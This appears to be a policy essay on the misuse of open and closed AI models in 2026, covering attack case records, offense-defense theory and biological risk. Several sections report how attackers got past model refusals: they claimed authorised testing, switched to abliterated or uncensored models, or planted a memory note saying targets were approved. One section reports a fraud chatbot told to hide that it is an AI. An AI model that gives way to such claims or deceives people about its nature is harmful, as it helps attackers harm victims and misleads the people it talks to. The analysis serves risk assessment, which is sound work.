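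In computer security, the criminal groups that gain the most are probably those with some skill, such as groups that can use ready-made exploits but not write their own. In June 2026, no open-weight model could take over a browser engine. By the end of August, one could do so using about a sixth of the known flaws in the test, at roughly $100 each. That is small compared with a typical ransom, so computing costs would not hold such a group back for long. It is more likely to run short of suitable victims, negotiators and safe ways to collect the money.

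An expert individual could already carry out many of these attacks, so a model gives uplift without lowering the minimum skill required. With a model's help, a skilled hacker could attempt far more targets in a week. A trained virologist has the laboratory habits that the novices in Hong's trial lacked, and might mainly need help with a neighbouring field, such as genetic design. The trial therefore provides almost no evidence about virologists, who would have less use for general instructions but could make much better use of a good answer. They would still need access to equipment and materials, and their colleagues might notice. For assessing pandemic risk, better measurements would be most valuable for this group.

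States with strong cyber services gain the least new ability. An open-weight model mostly saves them money and leaves no record with an American provider. A smaller state with money and laboratories but few specialists could gain much more. It would still need people who can tell when the model is wrong, and processors, which export controls may make harder to get.

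## What the record of actual misuse shows

By the end of 2026 there was a sizeable public record of what hackers had done with AI models, in addition to test results showing what people could do with them. Most of the documented attacks used closed models, but this does not show that closed models are more dangerous. Hosted services keep records of misuse, while misuse of a downloaded model may leave no record that anyone else can see.

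### Attacks with closed models

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it suspected of working for a state had run an espionage campaign using Claude as an agent that carried out attacks largely on its own. Anthropic could see the misuse because it happened on Anthropic's service. According to Security Today's *AI Used as Part of Sophisticated Espionage Campaign* (2025), the company spent ten days working out the extent of the operation, banning accounts and warning affected organisations as it went.

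Ten months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported that this way of working had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. One Russian espionage group had AI agents test its malicious software against security products and rewrite it until it went undetected. The group stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a network that extorts victims by threatening to publish stolen data, collected over 2,100 sets of login tokens from more than 40 corporate customers of one software provider in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of that work. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates had Claude search network equipment for unknown flaws around the clock, and one of the group's automated workflows found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month.

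Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they can't be used to estimate how often such attacks happen. It also has an interest in showing that it catches people who misuse its models. But it had the instructions the attackers gave Claude, so its account of what Claude contributed is unusually direct. None of the hackers used the company's strongest models, Fable and Mythos.

The most detailed view of a single attacker comes from OALABS, a security research group. A man broke into a server and installed stolen copies of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on it. The server's owner downloaded his working files, including logs of more than 1,000 sessions, and passed them on. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that he could type something as vague as "recon this", and Claude would look for exposed services, write an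 exploit and collect the data. He also carelessly asked Claude to edit his CV, which contained his full name.

The logs record break-ins at 14 or more companies but contain no evidence that the attacker made any money, even though Claude had estimated what the stolen data was worth. Claude blocked him nine times and Codex once. He usually got past the blocks by saying he was doing authorised security testing.

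OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* identifies the Claude model in this case as Opus 4.5 and suggests that people could probably repeat the attacks with less restricted models such as Kimi. That is plausible, because the open-weight model GLM-5.2 later got about as far as Opus 4.5 on AISI's simulated network. By the summer of 2026, a beginner who could pay for the machines could probably do with a downloaded model what this one did with a closed model early that year.

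Other attackers aimed for volume. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes an operation that scanned millions of targets for a single flaw, React2Shell, and confirmed more than 900 successful exploits. Its operator used Claude Code and OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, to help run it. The flaw was already public, so the automation mainly added speed and scale.

Skill still made a large difference. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, a study by Cisco's security research group, Talos, of logs that hackers had accidentally left exposed, contrasts experts who built pipelines for finding unknown flaws with novices who produced crude tools and could not improve them. One novice, who seemed to control nearly 2,000 hijacked Android televisions, had a model write software for flooding websites with traffic. The model began to object only after it had produced the basic version.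 A somewhat more skilled user had a model try about 1.9 million passwords on a website, and none worked. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the hackers in the study mostly used closed models.

### Attacks with open models

The best-known attack attributed to open models may not have used them. In August 2026 the Israeli security company Dream described a four-day campaign against an Asian government, which the Financial Times identified as Taiwan's. According to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026), up to eight agents worked in parallel, in 12 waves. They mapped 21 connected systems and got into 85 employee accounts by guessing passwords based on employee numbers. All but one of those accounts gave access to other internal systems without another login. The agents took more than 2,500 personnel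 records. Between waves, they searched the internet for techniques suited to the government's software.

The agents ran on two open-source programs, OpenClaw and Hermes, which pass instructions to a model and carry out its replies. Such programs work with closed models as well as open ones. TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* (2026) refers to eight open-source models, but it seems to mean the eight agents. The same article quotes Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck, who points out that Dream's report does not identify the model. SecureWorld adds that the models refused to carry out attack steps until the operators called the work authorised testing, which could have happened with either open or closed models.

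The evidence for the rest is mixed. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed an attack in July and said the hackers had combined manual work with AI agents, so "fully autonomous" is probably too strong. Dream declined to share its data with Reuters (Blanchard and Satter, 2026, *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign*). Hogue-Spears also found a contradiction in Dream's report. According to its summary, the attackers installed backdoors, but elsewhere the report describes a login check that blocked one. He saw no previously unknown security flaw in the attack it describes. The agents got in through familiar mistakes, such as test pages that the government had left open to the internet.

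A case that certainly involved an open-weight model did much less damage. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated a Chinese-speaking hacker who used DeepSeek with Hermes. Its report came out on 30 July 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits*. After the hacker gave it an initial task, DeepSeek chose a flaw, downloaded a public exploit and looked for vulnerable systems. When that failed, it compared ten families of products and switched to a more promising flaw. This attempt also failed, because the pages it needed to reach required a login. The hacker did steal data from three organisations and run commands on 11 other systems, but did so manually, in separate operations.

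He also used DeepSeek through its developer's own service, so he did not have the privacy of running the public weights himself. The developer could in principle have monitored him as Anthropic monitors its customers. OpenAI, whose models he had also tried, told Unit 42 that it had refused his prohibited requests and disabled an account it thought was his.

Cases in which the same person tried both a restricted and an unrestricted model are more informative. Cisco Talos describes a Spanish-speaking hacker who wanted to attack small applications inside the messaging service Telegram. One model's refusal stopped him only until he switched to an uncensored model, which did the work quickly. His agent then copied one application's database, with more than 1,300 users and several hundred cryptocurrency wallet records.

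Acronis' *BOSSAI*, published in November 2026, describes a less successful switch. A lone operator in Taiwan built a system of 12 agents and aimed it at hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. Commercial models helped him build the infrastructure, but they and hosted Chinese open-weight models resisted every request to find or exploit flaws. He switched to "abliterated" models, which have had their trained-in refusals removed, and ran them on his own machines. They were less effective, partly because he was short of computing power, and they often made mistakes. The agents skipped a Honduran military base because they classified it as outside their assignment.

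The attacker still broke into universities and emergency services and took medical data. Every hosted model had refused to help, so he probably used local models for much of the attacking, though he also had ready-made penetration-testing tools. The case partly supports both sides, because altered open models let him continue after those refusals, but the cost of running good ones limited how far he got.

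### Images, fraud and other frequent harms

Frequent harms should provide the best evidence about average harm. Sexual image abuse is still the clearest example of open models adding to that average. The evidence described earlier came from real cases rather than test scores.

Hosted generators can cause the same harm. In early 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot xAI offers on X, to make sexual images of real people. They did not need to install anything or find an altered model, and the images could appear directly where other people would see them. Keeping the weights closed did not prevent this harm while xAI allowed the requests.

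A company can cut off all users of a hosted generator at once, so hosted abuse may come in bursts, while abuse with downloaded generators continues at a steadier rate. It is hard to estimate how much either adds to the total, because someone who loses access to one generator may move to another. If people use a hosted service to make 1,000 abusive images and would otherwise have made 600 of them at home, closing the service prevents only 400.

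Fraud is even more common but much harder to attribute. Cisco Talos found a Russian-speaking hacker who was building a chatbot to cheat people out of cryptocurrency and had told it never to reveal that it was an AI. He had also stored a note in the model's permanent memory that all his targets were approved, so he did not have to get around its refusals in each new session. Anthropic reports a network of fake dating apps and a shop for stolen payment cards whose owner used Claude to develop it. These examples show how models help with fraud, but not how much they increase it. Victims can report what they lost, but they rarely know whether a model wrote the message that deceived them, let alone whether its weights were public.

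Counts of cyberattacks have the same weakness. Blanchard and Satter report that Taiwan's National Security Bureau recorded an average of 2.63 million Chinese attacks a day on key infrastructure in 2025, 6 percent more than the year before. That is a modest rise for a year in which open-weight models improved a great deal, but the figure doesn't measure damage, and it predates the much more capable models of 2026.

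### What observers cannot see

The way each hacking case came to light goes a long way towards explaining why closed models dominate the record.

| Case | Model | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Claude (closed) | Anthropic noticed it on its own service |
| Cases in Anthropic's 2026 report | Claude (closed) | Anthropic investigated its own users |
| Break-ins at 14 companies | Claude and Codex (closed) | A victim copied the attacker's files |
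| React2Shell operation | Claude (closed) | The operator left a server exposed |
| Attack on Taiwan's government | Not identified | Dream found an archive of about 1,400 files online |
| Chinese-speaking hacker | DeepSeek (open weights, used as a service) | His own agent made his home folder public |
| BOSSAI | Altered models on the operator's machines | Acronis obtained a full view of his infrastructure |

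Closed providers can look for misuse among their own customers, and some publish what they find. Nobody can monitor a model on a private machine this way, so outsiders usually learn of such an attack only if the attacker makes a mistake. In one case, the security company VULONE found an exposed server from which one operator had run 66 operations in 16 days and reached 48 systems (*China-Linked Hackers Targeted Governments Across Asia. We Hacked Their Infrastructure*, October 2026).

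Even outsiders who search for evidence of misuse may find mostly closed models. Most of the hackers Cisco Talos found used closed models, which is unsurprising given its source. It built its collection from the logs that programs such as Claude Code and Codex leave on a user's machine, and it noted that using cloud-based models leaves many such traces.

The public record can greatly understate the share of misuse that involves open models, because providers can't monitor private copies. Suppose hackers carry out 100 attacks with closed models and 100 with private copies of open ones. Providers detect and publish 20 percent of the attacks made with closed models, and attackers' mistakes reveal 2 percent of each kind. The public record would then contain about 22 attacks with closed models and two with open ones.

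The number of published cases therefore cannot show which kind of model people misuse more. Comparing the average damage in those cases would not be valid either, because the people known to have misused open models are disproportionately the careless ones, and careful attackers may do more harm. A rise in cases from one provider does not prove that misuse is growing, because the provider may have become better at finding it.

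Providers of closed models also miss a lot of misuse, so the difference in visibility between open and closed models is one of degree. Anthropic notes that an attacker with a stolen access key looks like the key's legitimate owner. One politically motivated hacker used only stolen keys to run a month-long campaign against European political parties and media, and took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions.

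Some conclusions hold despite this bias. One well-documented case can prove that something is possible, such as a beginner breaking into 14 companies. Comparisons within a case are also fairly reliable. For example, the BOSSAI operator's experience with hosted and local models does not depend on how many other operators remain hidden. Victims and investigators can also count some harms directly, such as abusive images, without access to the abuser's computer, though they may still be unable to tell which model made the image.

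### What a quiet month can prove

When Lambert reviewed the cyber debate in October 2026, GLM-5.3 had been out for more than a month and nobody had publicly linked it to a serious attack. This was a fair point against people who had predicted disaster, but how much it proves depends on how many such attacks could have happened without anyone publicly linking them to the model.

Statisticians have a simple rule for this. Suppose serious attacks arrive independently at an average rate of r a month. The chance of seeing none in n months is

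e^(−rn).

The chance of seeing no attacks in n months is 5 percent if the average rate is about 3/n a month, and lower at higher rates. At 95 percent confidence, n months without an attack are therefore consistent with any rate up to about 3/n a month. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

After one month without an attack, the limit is three attacks a month, or 36 a year. If no case had surfaced by early December, a little over three months after the release, the limit would be about one a month. Both figures assume that every serious attack becomes public and that investigators identify the model used. If only one attack in ten meets both conditions, the limits are ten times as high, at 30 a month after the first month and about ten a month by December.

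Disclosure also takes time. About five weeks passed between the attack on Taiwan and Dream's account of it. The attacker in the OALABS case had a stolen copy of Claude on his own server by 16 February, and the public learned of him in June. Even a well-investigated attack may therefore not become public within a month.

Lambert's point is stronger against predictions of a sudden wave. If GLM-5.3 had caused an average of one crippling and publicly traceable attack a week, the chance of a month without any would have been just over 1 percent. People would also notice a wave of hospital closures even if they could not name the model responsible. The BOSSAI case, which became public after Lambert wrote, does little to weaken his point. It involved theft of medical data but no crippling damage, and its operator was short of computing power, so is unlikely to have been running the full-size GLM-5.3.

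The absence of catastrophes so far is very weak evidence about how often they will happen. Meta released LLaMA in February 2023, and the nearly four years since then without a catastrophe from an open-weight model are consistent with a rate of up to about 0.8 a year, which is higher than anyone in the debate believes. Lowering that limit to 2 in 10,000, the figure in the earlier invented example, would take 15,000 years without a catastrophe. The four years are also less informative than they seem, because for most of that time the available models were far weaker than those of late 2026.

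Another approach is to predict misuse before it happens. The October 2026 Belfer Center study by Stephen Casper and three co-authors ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major terrorist attack using AI, whether cyber, biological or chemical, may occur. It focuses on mistakes by developers, distributors and governments that could contribute to such an attack. Such predictions can inform the dispute over open weights if they specify the type of model the attackers will use or the safeguard that will fail.

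One attack would still provide only limited evidence. Suppose one person expects 80 percent of such attacks to involve a downloaded model and another expects 30 percent. If the first attack did involve one, that would favour the higher estimate by less than three to one. Investigators would also have to find out which model the attackers used. Months after the attack on Taiwan's government, the public still did not know which model was involved.

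## Whether defenders gain more than attackers

Attack records include only attacks that happened, so they cannot show how many a released model prevented. Security researchers faced a similar problem twenty years earlier, when they argued about whether publishing source code helped attackers or defenders more. They developed a theory of when defenders gain, which can now be compared with some figures from 2026.

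### Why openness might make no difference

The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) that open and closed programs are equally secure under ideal conditions.

A large program has many flaws, and some are much easier to hit than others. Suppose that testers come across a particular flaw at an average rate of ε (epsilon) per hour. The chance that they still haven't found it after t hours is e^(−εt), so testing removes the common flaws first and leaves the rare ones. Suppose also that the flaws are spread evenly across orders of magnitude, with as many that take 10 to 100 hours to find as take 100 to 1,000. The number of flaws with a rate near ε is then proportional to K/ε, where K depends on how well the programmers wrote the code. Adding up the remaining flaws over all values of ε gives the rate at which the program still fails:

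∫ (K/ε) × ε × e^(−εt) dε = K/t.

The failure rate after t hours of testing is K/t, where K is a constant, so doubling the hours of testing halves the failure rate. An attacker looking for a way in is in effect another tester and finds flaws at the same rate.

Now suppose the developer keeps the code secret, and this makes every flaw λ times harder to find. (Here λ is a factor of difficulty, not the rate of attacks in the earlier model of harm.) Attackers work λ times more slowly. But the developer's testers were slowed down too, so their t hours removed only as many flaws as t/λ hours would have done with open code. The attackers' rate is

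(1/λ) × K/(t/λ) = K/t.

The factor λ, by which secrecy makes flaws harder to find, cancels because it slows testers as well as attackers. If λ is five, an attacker needs 50 minutes to find a flaw instead of 10, but the program also contains more flaws, because testers have removed fewer.

A released AI model makes flaws easier to find for anyone who runs it, which is the opposite of secrecy's effect. If the model helps attackers and defenders equally, Anderson's argument implies that releasing it makes no difference in the long run.

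Anderson's later paper, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, listed the assumptions behind the result. There must be enough flaws for statistics to apply, the flaws must be independent, people must find them at random, and developers must fix each one as soon as anybody finds it. Anderson did not think the real world was like this, and he meant the result to direct attention to the assumptions that fail.

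### What tips the balance

The long run can be years away. Suppose a program has had ten years of testing when a new model makes everyone ten times faster at finding flaws. The attackers' rate jumps from K/10 to K, because the program still has all the flaws that slower testing missed. After s more years of testing at the new speed, the rate is 10K/(10 + 10s), which returns to K/10 only after nine years. But if defenders also put in a hundred times as many hours, which is possible when software does the testing, the rate returns to K/10 in about a month.

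That calculation assumes immediate repair, which is rare. Anderson cites a study that found IBM fixed flaws in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time someone reported them. Customers may also have good reason to delay an update that could break a critical system. When Anderson wrote, most attacks over networks used flaws that already had a fix.

Attackers also need only one flaw. Anderson imagines a program with a million flaws, each of which takes a billion hours to find on average. An attacker will find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who spends a million hours will find and fix about 1,000 flaws, so the chance of having fixed the one the attacker uses is only about one in a thousand.

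Motivation also matters, since salaried testers are often much less persistent than people with a personal reason to break a system. In the early 1990s, students in Germany worked hard to break Sky TV's encryption because they could no longer watch *Star Trek* legally.

Well-funded internal testing helps defenders more than attackers. If a developer tests with full access to the code and attackers work without it, the program has as few bugs as an open one but is λ times harder to attack, so the attackers' rate falls to K/(λt). Project Glasswing applied the same idea to AI by giving selected defenders a better model than attackers had. Anderson doubted that this advantage would last in ordinary software, since tens of thousands of outside testers soon do far more work than a few dozen insiders. It may last longer now that a company with enough machines can do the work of thousands of testers.

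### The dispute over finding flaws

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Eric Rescorla questioned whether finding and fixing flaws makes people safer.

When a researcher publishes a flaw along with its repair, attackers learn about it too, and can attack everyone who has not yet installed the repair. Call the cost of these attacks C_pub. If the researcher says nothing, the flaw does harm only if an attacker finds it independently, which has some probability p. That attacker exploits it secretly for a while, at a cost of C_priv, until somebody notices and the public attacks begin. Publishing therefore reduces expected harm only if

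p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

If secret attacks do a tenth as much damage as public ones, p has to be above 91 percent.

Rescorla estimated p from how quickly the supply of undiscovered flaws was shrinking. He found no clear fall in the rate of discovery in four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1. If the supply is practically endless, two people will rarely find the same flaw, and publishing a flaw does more harm than good. Even on assumptions that favoured publication, finding half of the flaws took roughly three years.

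Two years later, Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, found the opposite for OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers prioritize security. They traced 140 flaws, reported over seven and a half years, back to the version in which each first appeared. Of the flaws already in the first version they studied, people reported 58 in the first half of the period and 28 in the second. Using a statistical model, they estimated that people had found about two thirds of these old flaws by the end. Progress was slow, though, with the median old flaw surviving for at least 2.6 years. Ozment had earlier estimated a faster decline from a smaller data set in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*.

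The disagreement is partly about data. Rescorla relied on a public database that did not reliably record when a flaw entered the code, while Ozment and Schechter checked the code itself. They also chose a system whose developers looked unusually hard for flaws. Neither study could measure how hard people searched, so a fall in reports might be partly due to fewer people looking.

Later work has not settled the matter. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues examined 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of the Firefox browser and found that both became more secure with age, although newer developers did not necessarily write safer code. But *Software Security Economics*, a 2012 study of three software systems, found no evidence that the rate of repairs falls over time, as theory predicts it should. Ozment and Schechter's method seems the most careful,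 and their results suggest that searching old code reduces the number of flaws left in it, but slowly.

AI could change this calculation because it probably makes independent rediscovery more common. People who run the same few models on the same code will tend to find the same flaws. Aspen Digital (2026), a technology programme of the Aspen Institute, reports that the security researcher Niels Provos reproduced findings from Mythos with weaker Claude models by giving them better supporting software. This is only suggestive, because finding a flaw is easier once someone else has shown that it exists. Rescorla called the frequency of rediscovery an open question in a June 2004 reply to a critic. If p, the probability of rediscovery, is now close to 1, keeping a flaw secret protects nobody for long, and publishing it is better whenever secret attacks do any damage at all.

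AI also makes it easier to turn a published repair into an attack, which raises C_pub. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos Preview built exploits that could run any code for 21 of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench, which supplies the repair for each flaw. One was more reliable than any publicly known exploit for the same flaw, which matters because a real attacker may get only one try.

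### Why a model is different from a flaw report

Several AI researchers who published language models in 2019 defended the decision with arguments from software security. They said that attackers would build such models anyway and that defenders needed to study them. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) doubted that these arguments apply to AI.

How much a publication helps attackers depends partly on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. The same factors apply to defenders, whose gain also depends on whether a good defence exists and how hard it is to spread. The people who gain most from a publication are skilled enough to apply it but could not have made the discovery themselves.

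Software flaws are relatively easy to fix. A developer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and users can install it over the internet. Physical systems are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. Social habits may be even harder to change. Shevlane and Dafoe mention criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice on the phone. People recognise each other by voice, and no software update can change that. Software that detects fake voices might have to monitor private calls, and would sometimes flag genuine voices as fake.

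They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. They consider only security, so the other benefits of publication could still outweigh the added harm from misuse.

Their argument is strongest for fraud. Wider access to a model that imitates people lowers mean harm from fraud only if banks and companies adopt new procedures, such as calling back on a known number before sending money, faster than criminals adopt the model. Defenders don't need the weights to introduce these procedures, but getting people to follow them is slow.

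The argument is weaker for models that find software flaws, such as GLM-5.3, because Shevlane and Dafoe think defence is easiest in software security. But releasing such a model still differs from publishing a report about a flaw in one program, whose developer can prepare a fix before the details are published. A released model can search thousands of programs for flaws that nobody has reported. No one can warn all the developers in advance, and some of the programs no longer have anyone to maintain them.

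### When both sides search harder

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* that when attackers and defenders both invest more, attackers benefit at first, but defenders benefit once investment is high enough. They compare this to building a wall along a border. An attacker can go around a wall that covers half the border, so a wall that covers all of it is much more than twice as useful. They find the same pattern in simple models of invasions and of cyberattacks that use undiscovered flaws.

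For example, suppose a software program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders independently find the same share of them. Attackers can use any flaw they have found that defenders have not repaired.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if defenders repair everything they find | Usable flaws if they repair half |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |
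| 99% | 1 | 50 |

If defenders repair every flaw they find, better searching helps attackers until each side finds half of the flaws, and helps defenders after that. If defenders repair only half of what they find, better searching never helps them. Suppose there are 100 flaws, and each side found 10 of them before a release and could find all of them afterwards. Defenders would have to repair more than about 91 to be better off than before.

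The example assumes that the two sides find different flaws by chance. If they run the same model, they will find many of the same flaws. That favours defenders who search first, as long as they repair flaws as quickly as the model finds them.

### Flaws found and flaws repaired in 2026

The best-documented test of this comes from Project Glasswing. Its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws in their own software by late May, and Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan over 1,000 open-source projects. Aspen Digital gives the results as of 22 May, about six weeks after the project began.

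| Stage | Open-source flaws |
|---|---|
| Total the model reported | 23,019 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,587 |
| Disclosed to the projects' maintainers | about 530 |
| Repaired | 75 |

Maintainers had repaired about 14 percent of the flaws Anthropic had told them about, and fewer than 5 percent of the serious flaws it had confirmed. Several asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not design repairs fast enough. Anthropic and Aspen Digital both conclude that the bottleneck is now checking and repairing flaws, not finding them.

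This was an early count, and Anthropic did not release the underlying data. The pace of repairs probably increased, since the first weeks included time spent checking and reporting the flaws. But if the pace had stayed the same, maintainers would have repaired only about 15 percent of the confirmed flaws by the time Z.ai published GLM-5.3, three months later. The partner companies may have repaired their own products faster, because they have paid staff and do not have to wait for volunteers.

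A flaw that only Anthropic knows about does little immediate harm, but it becomes dangerous once attackers get a model that can find it too. A slow start to repairs is therefore a reason to give defenders a longer head start and to avoid relying on it alone, since the flaws remain until someone fixes them.

The average time between the disclosure of a flaw and the first attack is now less than one day, according to the Zero Day Clock, a public dashboard cited by Aspen Digital. Meanwhile, the median time to fully resolve a flaw in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws rose from 32 to 43 days. In July, the security company Sysdig described what it considered the first documented case of an AI agent carrying out a ransomware attack from start to finish. The agent rewrote its exploit in 31 seconds, without human direction.

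The two measures of speed are not directly comparable, because one is a mean and the other a median, and they may cover different flaws. They also don't show that AI caused the slower repairs. But they differ greatly from Anderson's assumption that developers fix flaws immediately.

A rough measure of exposure is the number of publicly known flaws multiplied by the time people take to repair them. If a model doubles the number of flaws that become public, the repair time has to halve to keep exposure the same. The median repair time would have to fall from 32 days to 16, but it rose to 43. This measure leaves out the benefit of repairing a flaw that an attacker would otherwise have used in secret, which could be large if attackers have equally good models.

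### Small organisations with open models

Supporters of open weights often argue that a free model helps defenders who could never join a programme like Glasswing. These defenders do have useful tools. In late July, Cisco released Antares, a family of small open-weight models that look for flaws in codebases, and Capital One published VulnHunter, an open-source agent for the same purpose. The security firm AISLE says open models with good supporting software can match or exceed Mythos's findings in some open-source programs.

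These examples show what tools are available, but not how many small organisations use them or whether those that do suffer fewer break-ins. The Hugging Face investigation described earlier is a clear success for an open-weight model, but Hugging Face is an AI company with people who know how to run one. A dentist's office with a part-time technician would find that much harder.

Aspen Digital wants the US government to help infrastructure operators get open and closed models, but it also warns that models without people to check their output would produce "noise without signal". The open-source scan produced about 15 reported flaws for every one confirmed as real and serious. Many of the others may have been minor or still unchecked, but someone has to sort through them. An organisation that already has more known flaws than it can repair gains little from a longer list.

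Defenders have some advantages over attackers. Aspen Digital points out that they have legitimate access to their own systems, more computing power and far more people. A defender can give a model the full source code and a map of the network, which an attacker usually has to steal or reconstruct. But these resources only help once defenders have organised them.

Uren argues that governments should prepare for a time when anyone can run a model as capable as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, and should therefore focus on strengthening systems. Some projects now aim to ease the bottleneck in repairs. OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits started Patch the Planet in June to help secure open-source software. In July, the US government announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for coordinating work on flaws. Its published plans do not cover how it would check repairs or decide which come first.

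Wider access to a capable model lowers mean harm from cyberattacks if it reduces attackers' chance of success by a larger factor than it increases their attempts, assuming the damage per successful attack stays the same. If attempts rise by half, for example, the chance of success has to fall by more than a third. This seems achievable for browsers, phones and large online services, whose developers can fix a flaw and update nearly everyone within days. It is much less likely for hospital equipment that nobody can take offline, or for small open-source projects maintained by one overworked volunteer. The figures from the first half of 2026 suggest that defenders overall were not fixing flaws fast enough, but they predate GLM-5.3 and so cannot show the effect of its release.

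### Why biology is different

Defence against disease has no equivalent of a software update, so protection depends on stopping a dangerous pathogen from being made, noticing an outbreak early, and developing treatments and vaccines.

Anderson mentions the economist Hal Varian's observation that protection sometimes depends on the total effort of all defenders, sometimes on the effort of the most energetic one, and sometimes on that of the least energetic one.

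Gene-synthesis screening is close to the last case. Companies that make DNA to order can check customers and compare the requested sequences with those of known pathogens, but an attacker can order from any supplier that doesn't. Better screening software might help, but the lack of an open-weight model is not why a company refuses to screen.

Vaccine design is closer to the second case, because one successful team can supply a formula for everyone. A few well-equipped laboratories with access to a closed model could therefore provide much of the defensive benefit. A model also cannot remove most of the delay in getting a vaccine into use. The first COVID-19 vaccines came into general use about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, and testing and manufacturing took much of that time. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of HIV, which still has no vaccine. They note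 that publishing research on making a pathogen has less defensive value when no good countermeasure is available.

Disease surveillance depends more on total effort, because clinics and laboratories in many places have to test unusual cases and share the results. A cheap downloadable model might help a laboratory in a poor country interpret genetic data, or let it work without sending patients' records abroad. This is probably the best defensive argument for open weights in biology, but the laboratory would also need equipment, trained staff and somebody to act on its warnings.

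The extent to which attackers and defenders can use the same knowledge also varies by field. In software, knowing how to find flaws helps both the people who attack a program and the developers who repair it. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with nuclear engineering, where a design for a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker. Biology is in between. Knowing how a virus infects cells can help with both a weapon and a vaccine, but instructions for producing the virus help an attacker much more directly than they help a doctor.

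Wider access to a model lowers mean harm from engineered pandemics only if better countermeasures reduce the expected deaths per attempt by a larger factor than the model increases attempts. In Righetti's scenario, described earlier, AI raises the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15 to 1.0 percent. Countermeasures would then have to cut the average number of deaths per epidemic by 85 percent to keep mean harm unchanged. That scenario concerns AI in general, and an open-weight release might add much less danger. But only countermeasures that vetted scientists could not have developed with a closed model should count as a benefit of the release.
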